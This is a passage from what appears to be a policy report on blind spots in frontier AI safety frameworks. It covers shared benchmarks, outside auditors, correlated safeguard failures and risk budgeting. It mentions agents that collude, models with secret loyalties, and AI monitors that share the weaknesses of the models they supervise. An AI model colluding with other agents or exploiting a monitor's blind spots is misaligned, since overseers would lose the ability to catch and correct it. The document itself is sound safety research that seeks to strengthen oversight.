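Adding five more bodies barely reduces the risk if they copy as much as the first five did, while halving the amount of copying nearly halves it.

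The 30% is invented, and real bodies neither copy a whole list nor decide entirely on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, studies emotional dependence on AI, which most companies' frameworks omit. Bodies can also miss the same danger without sharing anything. If a danger is hard for everyone to measure, five institutes working separately might all give up on it, and having separate lists would not prevent that.

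### The same tests and the same testers

Developers share tests as well as category names. Several recur in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of what developers reported for their 2025 models. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research, WMDP covers knowledge useful for weapons and hacking, Cybench uses hacking exercises, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

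| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LAB-Bench | Yes | Adapted version | Yes | Not reported |
| WMDP | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Cybench | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

All four companies used virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. If relying on those questions leads one company to overestimate or underestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory, all four make the same mistake. Companies also borrow each other's tests. xAI tested Grok 4's persuasiveness with OpenAI's MakeMeSay game, although OpenAI had by then dropped persuasion from its framework.

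The companies also ran their own tests. Anthropic commissioned harder biology tasks, OpenAI wrote a set of questions about laboratory errors, and Google DeepMind had specialists question its model about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. These tests make a shared mistake about biology less likely, but they don't look for dangers outside the list.

There are few outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private ones, and notes that such evaluators often concentrate on particular risks. SecureBio tests models' biology capabilities, and Irregular tests their hacking capabilities. Irregular did this for both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, though it was still called Pattern Labs when it worked for OpenAI. These specialists are probably far better at their subjects than generalists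 would be, but a company worried about secret loyalties in its models, for example, would find few experienced testers.

Developers also decide what outsiders look at. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluation usually happens when a company opts in or pays for it, and some companies have given evaluators very little time. A company is most likely to want help with a danger it already watches. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats.

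In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations had until then given testers no access to developers' live internal systems. An evaluator who can read incident reports and watch models at work might notice an unlisted danger, but would also need to be free to publish the finding. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promised in their 2025 frameworks not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

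### What general safeguards would catch

General safeguards may still protect against a danger that has no dedicated defence. Companies train models to behave as intended, guard them against theft, monitor what agents do and release new models in stages. None of these measures requires the danger to have its own category. If general safeguards stopped half of the dangers that all five bodies missed, the 15% in the example would fall to about 7.6%.

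Training and monitoring would work better against some dangers than others. Both are mostly designed to prevent or detect misbehaviour, so they have a fair chance of stopping agents that collude or a user who asks for help with an unlisted weapon. They would do little to stop a whole society from relying on the same mistaken advice, because each conversation would look normal. If a company's leaders used its models to seize power, those leaders might also control the monitoring.

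General safeguards can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they will fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

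Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden leap in capability or a developer's unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of a safer model. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, though the overlap is far from complete. Their analysis was theoretical and left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently from the seven techniques.

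They often advise choosing a safeguard that fails in different circumstances over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, and it can add one more. One candidate fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the existing safeguard also fails. The other fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing safeguard. Both safeguards would fail together in 5% of cases with the first candidate but only 2% with the second, even though the second fails four times as often on its own.

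An AI model used as a monitor may also share the weaknesses of the model it watches. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 people to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found that many failed together, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. These results are only suggestive, because writing software is different from watching an agent for bad behaviour, but they are a reason not to rely on a model to supervise copies of itself. A monitor from a rival company might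 also be less independent than it seems.

### Why a common list is still useful

A common list makes results comparable. When several companies' models answer the same virology questions, outsiders can see which model is most dangerous, and a company can't easily reassure them by choosing an easy test. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international standards for managing risk and found too little harmonisation. Companies that set thresholds for the same risk defined them differently, and it was unclear whether a given tier meant the same amount of risk in every category.

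A shared list also lets developers share scarce expertise. Few people know enough about both dangerous viruses and AI to write a good test, but a small developer can use SecureBio's questions without hiring any of them. The list directs most testing effort at the harms that could kill the most people. If several bodies check the same danger with different methods, one can catch what another misses, which matters more for an engineered pandemic than for almost anything else.

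The list can even help against dangers that aren't on it, because abilities tend to improve together. A model that reaches a threshold for hacking has probably become better at other things, and the company's response may cover those too. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced because of Astra's cyber abilities could also reveal misbehaviour unrelated to hacking.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they point out that a model that has crossed a listed threshold may also have crossed others that nobody thought of, and that a remedy for the listed ability may not address them. Which view is right depends on the remedy, because closer monitoring protects against several dangers, while a filter that blocks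 requests about viruses protects against one. A company that responds to a cyber rating only with cyber filters gets little indirect protection against other dangers.

Collman and colleagues also explain why a test can miss even a listed danger. A model might help someone make a pathogen because it has practical laboratory knowledge, can quickly learn any skill, or is very good at planning and delegating. A company that tests only for laboratory knowledge could miss a model that is dangerous for either of the other reasons.

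### Planning for dangers that nobody has identified

MIRI is a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The three authors, who speak for themselves and not for MIRI, think that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on that belief. They reviewed five companies' frameworks as of March 2025 and argued that mature industries assume they have missed something important, while AI companies mostly rely on someone noticing the problem in time.

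They give examples from three industries. Petroleum companies often distinguish "Known" risks, which they have documented and either reduced or formally accepted, from "Unknown" risks, which the organisation did not expect, even if an employee did. Investigators of accidents and near misses are supposed to move risks from "Unknown" to "Known". Nuclear plants have so much redundancy that operators can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once. NASA often publishes estimates of the probability of a catastrophic failure, along with the probability at which it would halt.

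Collman and colleagues want AI companies to do something similar. Each company would estimate the total risk it creates, including from dangers it has not identified, and say how reliable it thinks its safeguards are and how much remaining risk it will accept. Collman and colleagues single out Anthropic's treatment of persuasion in its March 2025 policy. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because the ability was not yet well enough understood. But it also promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk, which is hard to do for a danger it doesn't understand well.

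Unlike a list, a numerical limit on total risk would make a company account for dangers it hasn't listed. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and it estimates that the dangers on its list account for 0.6%. That leaves 0.4% for everything else. If the company couldn't argue that unlisted dangers pose less risk than that, it would have to strengthen its general safeguards or slow down. A company that makes no allowance for unlisted dangers in effect assumes they add no risk.

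One objection is that the numbers would be guesses. As Ziosi and colleagues note, aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but aircraft engineers have decades of flights and crashes to learn from. NASA is a useful model, but some of its risk estimates have been badly wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

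Collman and colleagues accept that the estimates would be rough, but argue that publishing them lets critics challenge them. The shuttle example partly supports this, since the gap between the two estimates was a sign that something was wrong. But a company under commercial pressure could produce a reassuring figure as easily as NASA's managers did. The estimates would be most useful if some of them came from people who didn't answer to the company's leadership.

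### Searching without a list

Companies could also look for unlisted dangers more systematically. Of the twelve frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, nine scored 0% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk before release. Amazon and G42 suggested adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. None of the three described a search intended to find new categories of risk.

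Some companies did better at watching for new dangers after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, while nine companies scored 10% or less. Meta scored 75% for using what it finds to update its assessments, because it promises to design new tests for new threats. However, its process starts only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so staff might miss a danger at an earlier stage. Stelling and colleagues point out that the gap has not always existed, since OpenAI's 2023 framework promised such a search.

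Ziosi and colleagues explain that international risk standards set out a procedure for finding dangers, which includes asking what the organisation doesn't know, rather than supplying a list. Other industries have methods for doing this. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start with a disaster and work backwards through everything that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each part did more, less or the reverse of what its designers intended. For a chatbot that gives financial advice, asking "What if far more people use it?" quickly reveals the danger of millions of people making the same mistake. Researchers have hardly explored how well these methods work for the most capable AI models.

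A study like this would probably take a few specialists several weeks and cost much less than a laboratory trial with human participants. It could find dangers that people can imagine but that nobody is assigned to look for. It would also produce many false alarms, so staff would have to decide which findings to test. The specialists' backgrounds would limit what they found. A team of engineers in California might not think of the ways a model could inflame tensions around an election in Nigeria, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

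The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to search for risks beyond the four it lists. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code. But each company runs its own search and doesn't have to publish the risks it rejected.

The EU's AI Office could improve on this with little effort by collecting the risks that each developer considered and rejected, and publishing them together without naming the companies. If several companies rejected a danger because it was hard to measure, an institute could start work on a test for it. If one company rejected a danger as implausible but another had found evidence for it, the AI Office could ask the first to explain.

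Outside audits help less than they seem to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire a third party every year to check that they comply with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework. An auditor who checks whether a company kept its promises will not find a danger the company made no promises about. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly limited outside reviews to whether the company had followed its procedures.

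Brundage and colleagues propose wider audits that cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", which include emotional dependence on AI and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Audits like these would have covered the subject of the Raine lawsuit. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. They compare this to penetration testing, in which a client pays skilled hackers to break into its systems by any route they can find. Such audits would need far more staff and access than today's small pool of evaluators has, and they would still be unlikely to reveal a slow change spread across thousands of other organisations.

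### Dividing the work between institutes

Institutes in different countries could agree to cover different dangers, but this would mean fewer checks on the worst ones. Suppose there are five dangers, three of them on the common list, and five institutes that can each test for three. When an institute tests for a danger, it has a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the other institutes.

| How the institutes divide the work | Chance that all miss a listed danger | Chance that all miss an unlisted danger |
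|---|---|---|
| All five test for the three listed dangers | 0.24% | 100% |
| Three institutes test for each of the five dangers | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Four test for each listed danger; two test for one unlisted danger and one for the other | 0.8% | 9% and 30% |

If the five dangers are equally likely, the plan with the least expected harm depends on how much more harm a listed danger would do than an unlisted one. The even split is best if the listed danger would do less than about six times as much harm, covering the common list alone is best if it would do more than about 95 times as much, and the mixed plan is best in between. A pandemic could easily be 95 times worse than a wave of bad financial advice, but it is much less clear that a large cyberattack would be 95 times worse than a coup.

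The example probably overstates the value of overlap. If all five institutes rely on the same benchmark, the fifth will rarely notice something the other four missed, so even less would be lost if it tested for a different danger instead.

Governments are unlikely to let another country do all their testing for weapons or hacking, because each wants its own classified results. The mixed plan doesn't require this, since it moves only three of the fifteen assignments to unlisted dangers. The UK institute's work on persuasion and emotional dependence, and Singapore's on cultural bias, already amount to a loose division of labour, and the international network both countries belong to could make it deliberate. The network would also have to persuade developers to give institutes access for tests the developers hadn't asked for.

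### Revising the lists after incidents

The petroleum industry's practice suggests a rule for incidents and near misses that fit no category. The developer would have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to add a category, name the team or regulator responsible for the danger, or have an executive sign a statement that the company accepts the risk. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to take one of these steps for groups of agents that act together after the Hugging Face break-in, and xAI would have had to do so for sexual images of real people.

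The rule would have almost no drawbacks apart from some embarrassment, and it would work well for dangers that give small warnings before they do great harm. Brundage and colleagues list near misses among the early signs of eventual disaster in aviation and other dangerous industries. They also describe how slowly industries have learned from disasters. The United States began requiring drug companies to get approval before selling a new medicine only after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Waiting for an incident works poorly for a danger that might give no small warning first, such as a secret loyalty built into a model that a government has come to depend on.
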